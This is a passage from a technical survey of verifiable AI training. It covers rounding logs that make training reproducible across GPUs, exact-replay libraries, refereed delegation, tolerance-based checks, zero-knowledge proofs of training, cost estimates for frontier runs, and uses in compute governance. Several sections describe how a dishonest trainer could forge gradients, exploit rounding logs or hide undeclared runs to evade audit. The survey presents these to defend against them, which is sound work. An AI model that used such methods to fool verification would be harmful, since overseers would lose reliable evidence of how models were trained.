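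In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) obtained identical weights on different GPUs. In their scenario, a small company pays a provider to train a model and later suspects that the provider planted a backdoor or stopped early. The company asks an auditor to repeat the whole run on the auditor's own GPUs.

The method works because noise first appears in the last digits of a number. When computing both the network's output and the gradients, the trainer uses 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits, and rounds the output of every layer to 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven. The rounding usually removes the difference between two chips' results.

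Occasionally the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and rounding increases the difference. The following example rounds to two decimal places instead of 32 bits.

| Trainer's value | Auditor's value | Rounded separately | Trainer's log entry | Auditor's final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1250001 | 0.1249999 | 0.13 and 0.12 | up | 0.13 |
| 0.1200001 | 0.1199999 | 0.12 and 0.12 | ignore | 0.12 |

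In the top row, the auditor follows the log and rounds up, as the trainer did. In the bottom row, the trainer rounded down, but recording that direction would cause an error, because the auditor's value is slightly below 0.12 and would be rounded down to 0.11. The trainer therefore records a direction only when its value is further than a threshold $\tau$ from the rounded result.

The right threshold depends on the operation. For a convolution, which adds up many products, Srivastava and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.305 of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers. For normalization layers, where results differ less between chips, they could raise it to 0.499, so the trainer records a direction only for values almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers.

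Random number generation also differed between GPUs. Given the same seed, PyTorch produced identical random numbers on five GPU models only when asked for at most 40,960 numbers at a time. At 40,961, one of the GPUs returned different numbers, and at 69,633 another did. Srivastava and colleagues solved this by drawing random numbers in blocks of at most 40,960 and joining the blocks.

### Finding the first disputed step

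If the auditor's final weights differ from the trainer's, one of them made a mistake or cheated. To help a judge who can't repeat the whole run find out which one, Srivastava and colleagues adapt a Merkle-tree "verification game" from blockchain research.

The hash tree described earlier for publishing a training record is called a Merkle tree, and its top hash is called the root. Here the bottom row contains the hash of the weights at each checkpoint, in order, so changing one bit in any checkpoint changes the root.

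The trainer and the auditor first compare roots. If the roots match, every checkpoint matches and the audit is over. If they differ, both sides reveal the two hashes directly below the root. The left hash covers the earlier half of the run. If the left hashes differ, the first disagreement is in that half, and otherwise it is in the later half. The two sides then repeat the process within the half that contains the first disagreement.

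Suppose a run has 78,000 steps with a hash after every step, and the trainer secretly used a different batch at step 50,000. The search begins like this:

| Round | Steps covered by the left hash | Do the hashes match? | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–39,000 | yes | 39,001–78,000 |
| 2 | 39,001–58,500 | no | 39,001–58,500 |
| 3 | 39,001–48,750 | yes | 48,751–58,500 |
| 4 | 48,751–53,625 | no | 48,751–53,625 |
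| 5 | 48,751–51,188 | no | 48,751–51,188 |

Each round halves the number of steps in question. Since 78,000 is between $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ and $2^{17} = 131{,}072$, the search takes at most 17 rounds. It ends when the parties agree on the weights after step 49,999 but disagree on those after step 50,000. The judge loads the agreed weights, repeats step 50,000 and checks whose hash matches the result.

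The search also protects trainers, because an auditor can't just assert that something went wrong. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time loses the dispute. Because the search compares hashes, even a little noise would make it fail.

### Storage and slowdown

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on three NVIDIA GPUs (an A40, a Titan Xp and an RTX 2080 Ti). For both models, every pairing of trainer and auditor ended with identical weights. When they rounded without the log, the trainer's and auditor's weights diverged.

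| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 23 million | 117 million |
| Training | CIFAR-10 from random weights, 100 epochs | Fine-tuning on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare, one epoch |
| Rounding log per step | 91–96 MB | 18–20 MB |
| Time per step without the method | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time per step for the trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time per step for the auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |

So the trainer took up to 1.4 times as long as without rounding and logging, and the auditor up to 1.7 times as long. The slowdown compared with 32-bit training is probably greater. A step of 24 seconds is very slow for such a small network, which suggests that the baseline already uses 64-bit arithmetic. Graphics chips of this class are many times slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at 32-bit.

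The logs for the full ResNet-50 run, which has about 78,000 steps, come to more than 7 TB, while the model's weights take up 92 MB. Srivastava and colleagues report that their method needs less than a 140th of the storage of proof-of-learning for GPT-2, but that comparison assumes that proof-of-learning saves a checkpoint after every step. With one checkpoint every 140 steps, the two methods need about the same space. For ResNet-50, the log for a single step is as large as a checkpoint of the weights.

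The auditor needs almost none of this stored data. In a ResNet-50 training step, the trainer logged roughly 456 million rounding decisions, and the auditor needed about 25 of them. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded more coarsely, dropping the last five or six bits of each 32-bit number, the auditor needed none. Predicting which decisions the auditor will need could shrink the logs to almost nothing.

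The audit takes more computing time than the training, because the auditor repeats the entire run and works more slowly than the trainer. It therefore fails the condition that checking must not take more computing time than training. A verifier could use the rounding logs to recompute only a few randomly selected stretches, but then the trainer would have to keep full checkpoints as well as the logs.

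The log also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. If the trainer knows which GPU the auditor will use and finds $n$ values that fall close to a rounding boundary on both chips, it can choose which way to round each one. This gives it up to $2^n$ models to pick from. Srivastava and colleagues argue that these models are too similar for this to matter much. In their measurements, changing the GPU moved the weights by 1.1 in $\ell_2$ distance, while changing the order of the data moved them by 133. They leave open what a determined trainer could achieve.

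The correction rule as written also has a flaw, because the auditor follows the log without checking whether its own value is near a boundary. A trainer could log false directions for values that aren't near one and shift each of them by one unit in the last place. The auditor can prevent this by rejecting corrections to such values.

### Fixing the order of arithmetic

A more direct approach is to make every chip do the arithmetic in the same order. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) describe a library called RepOps that does this. Most of them work at Gensyn, which is building a network that trains models on other people's machines. Large matrix multiplications took less than 30 percent longer with RepOps than with standard PyTorch. Running or training Llama-3.1-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, took around 60 percent longer on an A100 GPU.

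The same company later used RepOps to train a language model with 1.61 billion parameters from scratch. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish determinism, which means getting the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, which means getting the same result on different machines and is harder to achieve. They released software that lets anyone repeat a step of the run on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get the same bits.

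Fixing the order of addition isn't enough to make training exactly reproducible across different chips. Some chips compute $a \times b + c$ in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default, so RepOps makes every chip replace them. In general, it makes every chip match the least capable one. RepOps also computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so the result doesn't depend on how a chip divides up the work.

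A run on many machines also has to deliver its data in a fixed order. Ordinary data loaders produce different batches when the number of machines changes. Donaghy and colleagues arrange the dataset as one sequence of numbered windows, each 4,097 tokens long, before assigning windows to machines. They can then replace or add machines mid-run without changing the data for any step, and an auditor with a single computer can reconstruct the same batches.

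Nobody could repeat the whole run on one computer, so they propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. They have published the dataset, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. They also claim that a single hash of the run proves that the model "was trained exactly as declared". The hash commits them to one account of the run, but it is evidence of honest training only for the steps that somebody has repeated.

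### Competing trainers and a referee

Arun and colleagues built RepOps for refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same job to two or more trainers. Honest trainers must produce identical results. If the results differ, a referee with very little computing power finds out who is wrong. The client gets the correct model as long as at least one trainer is honest, and doesn't need to know which one.

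The search for the first disagreement resembles the one above but takes fewer rounds. Instead of halving the run, each trainer sends the hashes of $N$ evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee picks the first interval in which the hashes diverge, and both trainers repeat that interval and save $N$ new checkpoints inside it. With $N = 100$, a run of 78,000 steps takes three rounds. Each trainer repeats at most this share of its original work:

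$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

That is about 1 percent for $N = 100$ and about 5 percent for $N = 20$. For a model with 8 billion parameters, storing the weights alone takes a few hundred gigabytes with $N = 20$ and a few terabytes with $N = 100$.

Even one training step of such a model may be too much for the referee to recompute. So the trainers also hash the inputs and outputs of each operation in the disputed step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation where the trainers had the same inputs but different outputs, and recomputes only that one. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

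To get this certainty, the client has to pay for the job at least twice, and RepOps makes each copy slower. The guarantee also fails if all the trainers cheat. If they collude on the same false result, there is no dispute to referee. Refereed delegation is therefore a reasonable choice for a client who can hire strangers at random, but it suits an audit of a large developer much less, because nobody else is likely to have trained a second copy.

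### Two schemes from 2026

*OVIG* addresses the weaknesses of a fixed tolerance without requiring exact agreement. It keeps a tolerance but measures differences between gradients, entry by entry. To test whether a forger could exploit the differences still allowed, Su, Yao and colleagues added a small term to the gradient at each step to change one of the model's answers. They chose answers the model was already unsure about and made the term as large as the verifier's check would allow. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against *OVIG* and against a tolerance on the straight-line distance between weights, as in the original protocol.

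| Model | Weight distance, interval of 1 step | Weight distance, 100 steps | Weight distance, 2,000 steps | *OVIG*, any of these intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (text classifier) | 2% | 5% | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (language model) | 0% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

This is good evidence that a tolerance can work if the verifier measures the right thing. But the evidence covers only one family of attacks, and *OVIG* explicitly excludes attacks on the optimizer's state.

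The overhead is low in the worked example, a million steps of fine-tuning with a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. If a committee checks 5 percent of the run, the reported increase in total computation is 14.3 percent. That looks low, because the committee has five members who each repeat the selected stretches, which should add about 25 percent. The record takes up 46.5 GiB, compared with 90.6 TiB for a checkpoint after every step. But this run changes only 24.9 million of the model's roughly 4 billion parameters and uses an optimizer that stores no state. Training the whole model would need about 160 times as much space, and using Adam would triple that.

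Su, Yao and colleagues also calculate that the rounding logs of Srivastava and colleagues would take 1,149 times as much storage in this setting and add 4.75 times as much verification overhead. The setting favours *OVIG*, because the logs have to cover the whole network even when training changes only a small part of it.

Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* mostly requires exact agreement, and it avoids differences between chips by repeating the selected steps on the trainer's own hardware, with the same compiled code and the original inputs. The program compares the complete optimizer state, the hash of the compressed weights and one randomly chosen weight. The code must still add in the same order every time on that chip. The overhead already mentioned, at most 19 percent in training time, applies when the program repeats 1 percent of the steps.

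Noise becomes a problem again when an outsider checks that a published model belongs to the certificate. The outsider has to compress the published weights again, perhaps on a different chip, and the result may differ in its last digits. Liu and Sharma prove this comparison secure only for exact arithmetic, but in their experiments they allowed a relative difference of one part in 100,000. The outsider can check the certificate on a single processor core as it arrives.

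### The case against requiring identical bits

Existing training programs are hard to make reproducible, partly because much of their arithmetic runs in libraries whose source code chip makers don't publish. Users of NVIDIA's cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices, have only incomplete information about the order in which it adds. The hardware is another obstacle. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the circuits that do most of the multiplication on an NVIDIA GPU add small groups of numbers in an order built into the chip, which software can't change. A library that adds in the same order on every chip must either imitate those circuits or avoid them. Compared with a program that makes full use of the circuits, avoiding them could add far more overhead than the 60 percent that Arun and colleagues measured.

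Some operations have no deterministic version. If a program uses one, PyTorch's deterministic mode stops it with an error message, and the developer has to rewrite that part. Even when the program runs, switching on the mode may not reduce the reproduction error, as Jia and colleagues found with ResNet-50.

Software updates can also prevent exact reproduction. Above the level of the circuits, the order of addition usually depends on the size of the matrices, the number format and the library version, so updating the library halfway through a run may change the order for every later step. A verifier who checks the run two years later needs the old version, and perhaps a chip that it supports.

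Finally, honest developers bear the cost of reproducible arithmetic whether or not anyone audits them. If a run costs $10 million and reproducible arithmetic makes it take 60 percent longer, the developer pays about $6 million more. A verifier who accepts a tolerance and recomputes 5 percent of the run spends around $500,000. Calibrating a tolerance therefore looks cheaper, provided the check still catches forged runs.

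### Recent progress on these obstacles

Closed libraries don't always prevent exact reproduction. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes how experiments on cuBLAS, whose source code is closed, revealed enough about its order of addition to write open replacements. These matched cuBLAS bit for bit on three recent NVIDIA GPUs (the GB300, GB200 and H100) in 16-bit formats and one 8-bit format. A verifier could use the replacements long after the vendor changes its library, though presumably someone would have to repeat the experiments for each new version that developers train with.

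Fixing the order also slows computation less than it used to. The same researchers changed a compiler so that the code it produces always adds numbers in one particular tree-shaped order. Of the 27 routines they tested on the GB300 and H100, 19 ran within 10 percent of the speed of the unrestricted version.

Determinism has slowed attention, which relates each token to the others, more than any other part of a language model. Many groups of threads contribute to the same gradient, and a deterministic program makes them wait for one another. *DASH* (2026) reports that this reduces the speed of the gradient calculation by up to 37.9 percent in FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a loss of up to 25 percent for its successor, FlashAttention-4. *DASH* also changes the order in which the threads work, which made the deterministic calculation up to 1.28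 times as fast on H800 GPUs. If that speedup applied to the worst case, the loss would fall from 37.9 to about 20 percent.

These percentages apply to one calculation, so the effect on a whole training step is smaller. If computing the gradient of attention takes a fifth of a training step's time, a 37.9 percent loss of speed in that calculation makes the step about 12 percent longer.

Running a finished model reproducibly also slows it down less than it used to. This matters for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early set of routines produced identical output in 1,000 repeated runs of Qwen3-8B but reduced speed by about 61.5 percent. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, cut that loss to about 34 percent and extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement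 learning. Another project, LLM-42, generates text at normal speed, then checks it and redoes the parts that don't match. It does this extra work only for users who need exact results.

Much of the overhead comes from requiring different kinds of chip to produce identical results. A verifier who has the same chips and library versions as the developer avoids most of this overhead, because the order of addition then varies only in routines where threads add their results as they finish. A government could require this matching setup, but independent auditors would need access to the same expensive hardware.

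*OPEN-1B* is the best evidence so far that exactly reproducible training is feasible for a language model trained on many machines. But Donaghy and colleagues adjusted the model's design and wrote their own arithmetic library and data loader to achieve it. A developer whose training program is already written would have to make similar changes before starting the run, because nobody can add exact reproducibility to a training record afterwards.

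## What verification costs for large models, by recomputation and by cryptographic proof

A verifier has to repeat part of the training, whether it requires a bit-for-bit match or accepts results within a tolerance. One machine is enough to do this for the small image classifiers in most of the early experiments, but the largest language models require a data center.

### The arithmetic for a frontier run

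By September 2025, the largest estimate that the research group Epoch AI had published for a training run was about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, for xAI's Grok 4. Suppose each of the verifier's GPUs performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, roughly what an H100 achieves in a large run. Repeating 1 percent of the training then takes

$$\frac{0.01 \times 5 \times 10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 1.25 \times 10^{10} \text{ seconds} \approx 145{,}000 \text{ GPU-days}$$

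The check takes 145 days on 1,000 GPUs, or two weeks on 10,000. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, the check costs about $7 million and the whole run about $700 million.

A bigger training run doesn't need more random checks to catch a given share of invalid updates, but each check takes more compute. The compute per check also depends on the checkpoint interval. The table assumes 100,000 steps and 300 checks.

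| Checkpoint interval | Cost of one check | Share of training repeated | Cost of 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | $6,900 | 0.3% | $2.1 million |
| 10 steps | $69,000 | 3% | $21 million |
| 100 steps | $690,000 | 30% | $208 million |

With an interval of 1,000 steps, the run has only 100 stretches, so 300 separate checks aren't possible. The checks in the first row take little compute, but they require a checkpoint after every step. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each checkpoint takes 4.9 TB, including Adam's averages, and the run's 100,000 checkpoints take 486 PB.

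### What the arithmetic leaves out

A figure in GPU-days doesn't show whether the model fits in the verifier's GPU memory. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a 4.9 TB checkpoint fills 61 of them, and computing gradients takes more. With fewer GPUs, the verifier would have to keep moving parts of the model in and out of memory, which is very slow.

The verifier also has to know how the developer divided the work. Large runs split the batch, the layers and often the individual matrices across GPUs. A verifier that splits them differently gets different rounding errors, which it must either avoid or allow for in the tolerance.

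The verifier also needs the training data for the steps it recomputes. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the published $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations for Llama 3.1 405B imply about 16 trillion tokens. Recomputing one percent of the run would require about 160 billion of them. That much text fits on a single disk, but the developer may not want to hand it over.

Faulty chips can make an honest training run fail an exact check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite evidence that in large data centers, one silent error, a wrong result without any warning, occurs per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. They estimate 100 to 1,000 such errors for a run like Llama 3.1 405B's. If each one affects a different step out of 100,000, a verifier who repeats 300 random steps and demands identical bits has a 26 to 95 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch. An exact check at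 this scale therefore needs a way to excuse mismatches caused by faulty hardware. A cheating developer could use the same excuse, and nobody has yet shown how to reliably distinguish hardware faults from cheating.

### How large a language model anyone has checked

Published experiments have used much smaller models than these. *OVIG* used the largest language model, with about 4 billion parameters, but trained only a small part of it. The largest model that any of these experiments trained in full was Liu and Sharma's, with 2.02 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is 200 times as large.

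*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that nobody can detect a tampered model by comparing hashes, because two runs of the same procedure produce different weights. That's true of ordinary training but not of all training, since Donaghy and colleagues made every step of their run exactly repeatable. *The Grand Software Supply Chain* suggests using hashes to check the deterministic steps, such as preparing the data and converting the finished model to a smaller number format, so that only the training itself would need a different kind of evidence. It adds that the promising techniques for producing that evidence don't yet exist at the scale of frontier runs.

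### Keeping weights and data from the verifier

A commercial developer that lets someone repeat its training steps exposes a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. *OVIG* explicitly offers no privacy for the data once the committee starts to replay a stretch of training. When rival states verify each other's training runs, the verifier may be the party the developer most wants to keep the model from.

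A verifier can repeat training steps inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs a known program and hides its contents even from the machine's owner. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, a client recomputes blocks of a fine-tuning run in such an environment and checks that the results match the recorded values within a tolerance. Checking a block requires only the values at its edges, so the client can check many blocks in parallel on separate machines.

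This shifts trust to the chip's maker. *OVIG* cites recent attacks on AI programs running in such environments. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that only a few companies make the hardware, which is a serious weakness in a treaty between countries that don't trust each other's suppliers. They estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

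### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

Alternatively, the developer can do all the computation and give the verifier a mathematical proof that it was done correctly. For a training run, the developer might prove that it knows a dataset, starting weights and finished weights that match published hashes, and that a specified training program produces the finished weights from the dataset and starting weights.

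A proof system is sound if a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Many systems are also succinct, meaning their proofs are short and quick to check. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, warn that people often call any succinct proof "ZK", although a short proof doesn't necessarily hide anything.

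It may seem impossible to check a calculation without repeating it, but a method known as Freivalds' algorithm does this for matrix multiplication, the bulk of the work in a neural network. Suppose the prover claims that $C = AB$, where all three are $n \times n$ matrices. The verifier picks a random vector $r$ and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications instead of $n^3$, which is about 5,500 times fewer for $n = 16{,}384$, a typical width in Llama 3.1 405B. If the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime $p$, a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/p$. Proof systems combine related shortcuts with commitments to the matrices, so the verifier never has to see them.

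A cryptographic proof takes little work to verify, but the prover must express the whole calculation as equations, called constraints, and do a great deal of extra computation to show that they all hold.

### Why training is harder to prove than inference

Inference, or running a finished model, takes a single pass through the network. A training step takes about three times as much computation, and the Adam optimizer adds a square root and a division for every weight. The prover also has to link the steps together, and a large run has hundreds of thousands.

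Rounding is also a problem. Computing $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ in floating-point arithmetic involves adding numbers in different orders, which gives slightly different results, so Freivalds' test would reject even a correctly performed GPU calculation. Most existing systems avoid this by first converting the model to integer arithmetic, but the proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider that acceptable for inference but not for training, where the purpose is to establish what the GPUs did. A developer could instead train in integer arithmetic from the start, but would lose much of the speed of its chips.

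Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run multiplies its cost by about 500,000. Proving a $100 million run would then cost $50 trillion.

### Systems that prove training

The early systems handle small models. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the 2023 scheme by Garg and colleagues proves that a committed model came from running a declared algorithm on a committed dataset, but it is practical only for demonstration models such as logistic regression. zkDL covers the training of image networks with tens of millions of parameters. Kaizen, from 2024, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier, so a run of 78,000 steps would take more than two years to prove.

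A 2025 approach based on "optimum vicinity" avoids the steps altogether by proving that the finished weights are close to the best possible ones. This is feasible when the loss has a single lowest point $W^*$ and curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction, because then

$$\|W - W^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(W)\|}{\mu}$$

The prover only needs to show that the gradient over the whole dataset is small, however long the training took. But the resulting bound on the model's distance from the minimum doesn't apply to language models, because the loss of a deep network has many minima. Proving that a model is close to a minimum also doesn't show which steps the prover took.

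For language models, researchers have mostly used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. VeriLoRA proves the forward pass, the gradients and the update for one batch on OPT-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports faster proofs and combines the proofs of all the steps into one file of 4 to 6 MB, which takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. Its method raises perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 2 to 3 percent. These figures come from a preprint and would be more convincing if another group had reproduced them.

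Liang and colleagues leave the training process out of the proof. In their scheme, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model performs on them. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer can't tune the model to those texts. The time the proof takes doesn't depend on the length of the training run.

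| System | What it proves | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step of VGG-11 | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step, 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step, 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

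The figures in the last two rows come from measuring the main operations separately, not from measuring a complete proof. More importantly, a score is not evidence of how the developer trained the model, because someone who had stolen the weights could produce the same proof. An auditor can still use the scheme to check some things, such as whether the model refuses dangerous requests in the test or has a suspiciously low loss on a particular passage.

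### A design for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the cost of existing proofs comes from the way researchers have built them and isn't fundamental. Their design covers the pre-training of dense language models, in which every token passes through the whole network. The developer first publishes a commitment to a private description of the training step, the dataset and the starting weights:

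$$h = H\big(H(\text{description}) \,\|\, R(\text{dataset}) \,\|\, R(W_0)\big)$$

$H$ is a hash, $R$ is the top hash of a hash tree, and $\|$ joins strings. The description lists every operation, the number formats, the order of addition and the random seeds. The auditor sees only the hash of this description, so the architecture stays secret except for the number of layers and the model's rough size.

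During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step. Since the developer computes these hashes, it could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened. An independent device on the cables between the servers therefore also hashes the traffic. Ideally, the auditor would own this device. A cheaper version uses programmable network cards in the developer's servers, but these are easier to tamper with.

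Once the hashes are fixed, the auditor picks a step and some entries in its results. Suppose it picks row 5, column 9 of a matrix product. The developer reruns that part and gives the proof program row 5 of the inputs, column 9 of the weights and the resulting number. The program confirms that all three match the published hashes and recomputes the number from the row and column. If the result was also sent over the network, the program checks it against the device's record. The auditor receives a proof that everything matched, but doesn't see any of the numbers.

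### Proving the GPU's own arithmetic

The central idea is to prove the rounding as well. The proof program splits each floating-point number into a sign, an exponent and a fraction, each stored as a whole number. To check that $1.5 \times 2.5 = 3.75$, for example, it writes the factors as $1.5 \times 2^0$ and $1.25 \times 2^1$, multiplies the fractions to get 1.875, adds the exponents to get 1, and then applies the standard's rounding rule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum takes about 90 constraints, with a plausible range of 50 to 150.

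Proving every entry this way would be hopeless. One product of a $2{,}048 \times 16{,}384$ matrix with a $16{,}384 \times 16{,}384$ matrix needs about $5 \times 10^{13}$ constraints. The program therefore checks 4,605 random entries out of 33.5 million, which reduces the work about 7,000-fold. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is

$$0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}$$

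A developer who alters only 0.01 percent of the entries escapes detection 63 percent of the time. The paper acknowledges that it is an open question whether changes that small could usefully steer a training run. The cryptography guarantees that the sampled entries are correct, but for the rest the auditor relies on the same statistical reasoning as a verifier who recomputes randomly chosen updates.

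### Estimated costs and what they leave out

This is the proposed mix of checks for a run like Llama 3.1 405B's, assuming a $100 million budget and 100,000 steps. The times are for 1,024 GPUs.

| What the auditor checks | Time per proof | Cost per proof | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, in one direction | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
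| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| All 126 layers of a step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total is $326,000, or about 0.3 percent of the budget. The training slowdown costs more than that, because deterministic arithmetic adds an estimated 1.6 to 8.2 percent and hashing another 0.5 to 1.5 percent. The developer would pay roughly 2 to 10 percent extra, which is the basis for the paper's claim of "single-digit-percent" overhead.

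The estimate for proving a full step looks much too low. It assumes 2,048 tokens, but training on 16 trillion tokens in 100,000 steps uses 160 million tokens per step. Each entry of a weight matrix's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so checking 4,605 entries for one matrix would take about 18 hours on the same GPUs, and each layer has seven such matrices. The auditor could instead check the contribution of one small part of the batch, but would then learn little about the rest of the step.

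The storage estimate is also somewhat low. The plan keeps the weights from the last 100 steps, at 810 GB each, or 81 TB in total. Proving an Adam update also requires the optimizer's two running averages, which would raise the total to several hundred terabytes, still manageable for a large developer. To check earlier steps, the developer would have to keep the data from every step or replay the training from older checkpoints.

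### What exists so far

The most direct measurement of how much determinism slows training comes from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s, and deterministic settings slowed it by 1.6 percent with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 percent with 4,096 and 8.2 percent with 8,192. The slowdown grows with sequence length, and current models often use longer sequences. The test also didn't split individual matrices across GPUs, as large runs commonly do. When matrices are split, the available deterministic settings reduce communication speed between GPUs in a server by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the milder setting could make each training step take 6 to 10 percent longer, and they propose custom software to avoid this.

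A first version of the hashing program slowed training by 1.6 to 3.3 percent, so the 0.5 to 1.5 percent slowdown included in the total assumes a more efficient version. The proving speed of a million constraints per second per GPU is also an assumption.

Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of gradient computation in native floating-point arithmetic for a model with even a million parameters. The paper calls this its riskiest milestone and says that failure would mean redesigning the protocol. Nobody yet has a reliable way to match the bytes on the network cables to the numbers in the training program, either. The paper lists both among 13 open problems, along with mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centers, so the design doesn't yet cover much of how developers now train their largest models.

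It forecasts a working prototype within about 36 months. That seems optimistic, because it depends on several research groups solving difficult problems at the same time. Still, the design gives good reason to doubt that the 500,000-fold overhead is a permanent barrier.

### Comparing the three methods

| | Recomputation with a tolerance | Exact replay | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover's cost | Saving checkpoints | Checkpoints, plus slower training: about 2–8% on matching chips, around 60% across different chips | Seconds to minutes per step for small models and LoRA; an estimated 2–10% of training cost in the 2026 design |
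| Verifier's cost | Computation for every step it repeats | The same | Usually under a second per proof |
| Secrecy | Verifier sees weights and data | Verifier sees weights and data | Both stay hidden |
| What the parties must trust | The verifier's discretion and the calibration | The verifier's discretion and matching software | The cryptography and the proof program; in the 2026 design, also the network devices |
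| Largest language model shown | 4 billion parameters, 25 million of them trained | 2.02 billion on the trainer's own hardware, 1.61 billion across chips | 13 billion, for single LoRA steps |

For now, only recomputation could plausibly check a frontier run. Repeating 1 percent of the training adds only 1 percent to the cost of the run. The harder problem is finding a place where both sides will let the weights and data be read. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for such a place, so they are most valuable between parties who can't agree on one.

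### Uses in regulation and international agreements

Rules for the largest models often apply above a certain amount of training computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which sets the threshold at $10^{25}$ operations, and a US executive order, which set it at $10^{26}$ until its revocation in 2025. Both relied on developers to report their own figures.

In their design, a developer could instead commit to an upper limit before training starts. Each proof would carry a running total,

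$$F(t) = F(t-1) + F_{\text{step}}(t) \le F_{\max}$$

and the developer couldn't produce a valid proof once the total passed the limit. A developer who wanted to use more computation than it declared would need a wider network, more layers, more data or more steps. A wider network has weight matrices of the wrong shape, extra layers break the chain of hashes, undeclared data doesn't match the committed dataset, and the network devices count the steps. The paper puts the cost of checking all this at $15,000 to $25,000, far less than checking every detail of the procedure.

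*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists proof-of-learning among the available ways to verify agreements between states. Inspectors would check logs from a sample of chips against the developer's training record, much as in Shavit's scheme. Other proposals it surveys would let chips start a large run only when every party to the agreement has signed for it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that records the traffic in and out of a cluster, so that inspectors have evidence the developer couldn't have written afterwards.

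The tools surveyed in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, including proof-of-learning, remain proposals. The paper describes many of them as hypothetical and speculative, and does not claim that they can be built.

### Runs that nobody declared

A training record is evidence only about the run it describes. A developer can hand over a flawless record of one model's training and train another model in secret. Checking the first run by recomputation or zero-knowledge proof will not reveal the second.

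The verifier can instead try to account for all the computing time by counting the developer's chips, estimating how much they could have computed and subtracting what the verified runs used. The remainder limits the size of any hidden run. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, such accounting could support negative claims, such as that a developer did not carry out a certain kind of training. Verified records make the accounting more reliable, because a developer can't use an invented run to explain how the chips were used.

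The accounting has to be very precise. A run of $10^{25}$ operations takes about 290,000 GPU-days at the speed assumed above, or 2,900 GPUs for 100 days. That adds only 2 percent to the computation of a developer with a declared run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Failed jobs, idle time and small experiments could easily account for 2 percent, and so could uncertainty about how much verification slows training.

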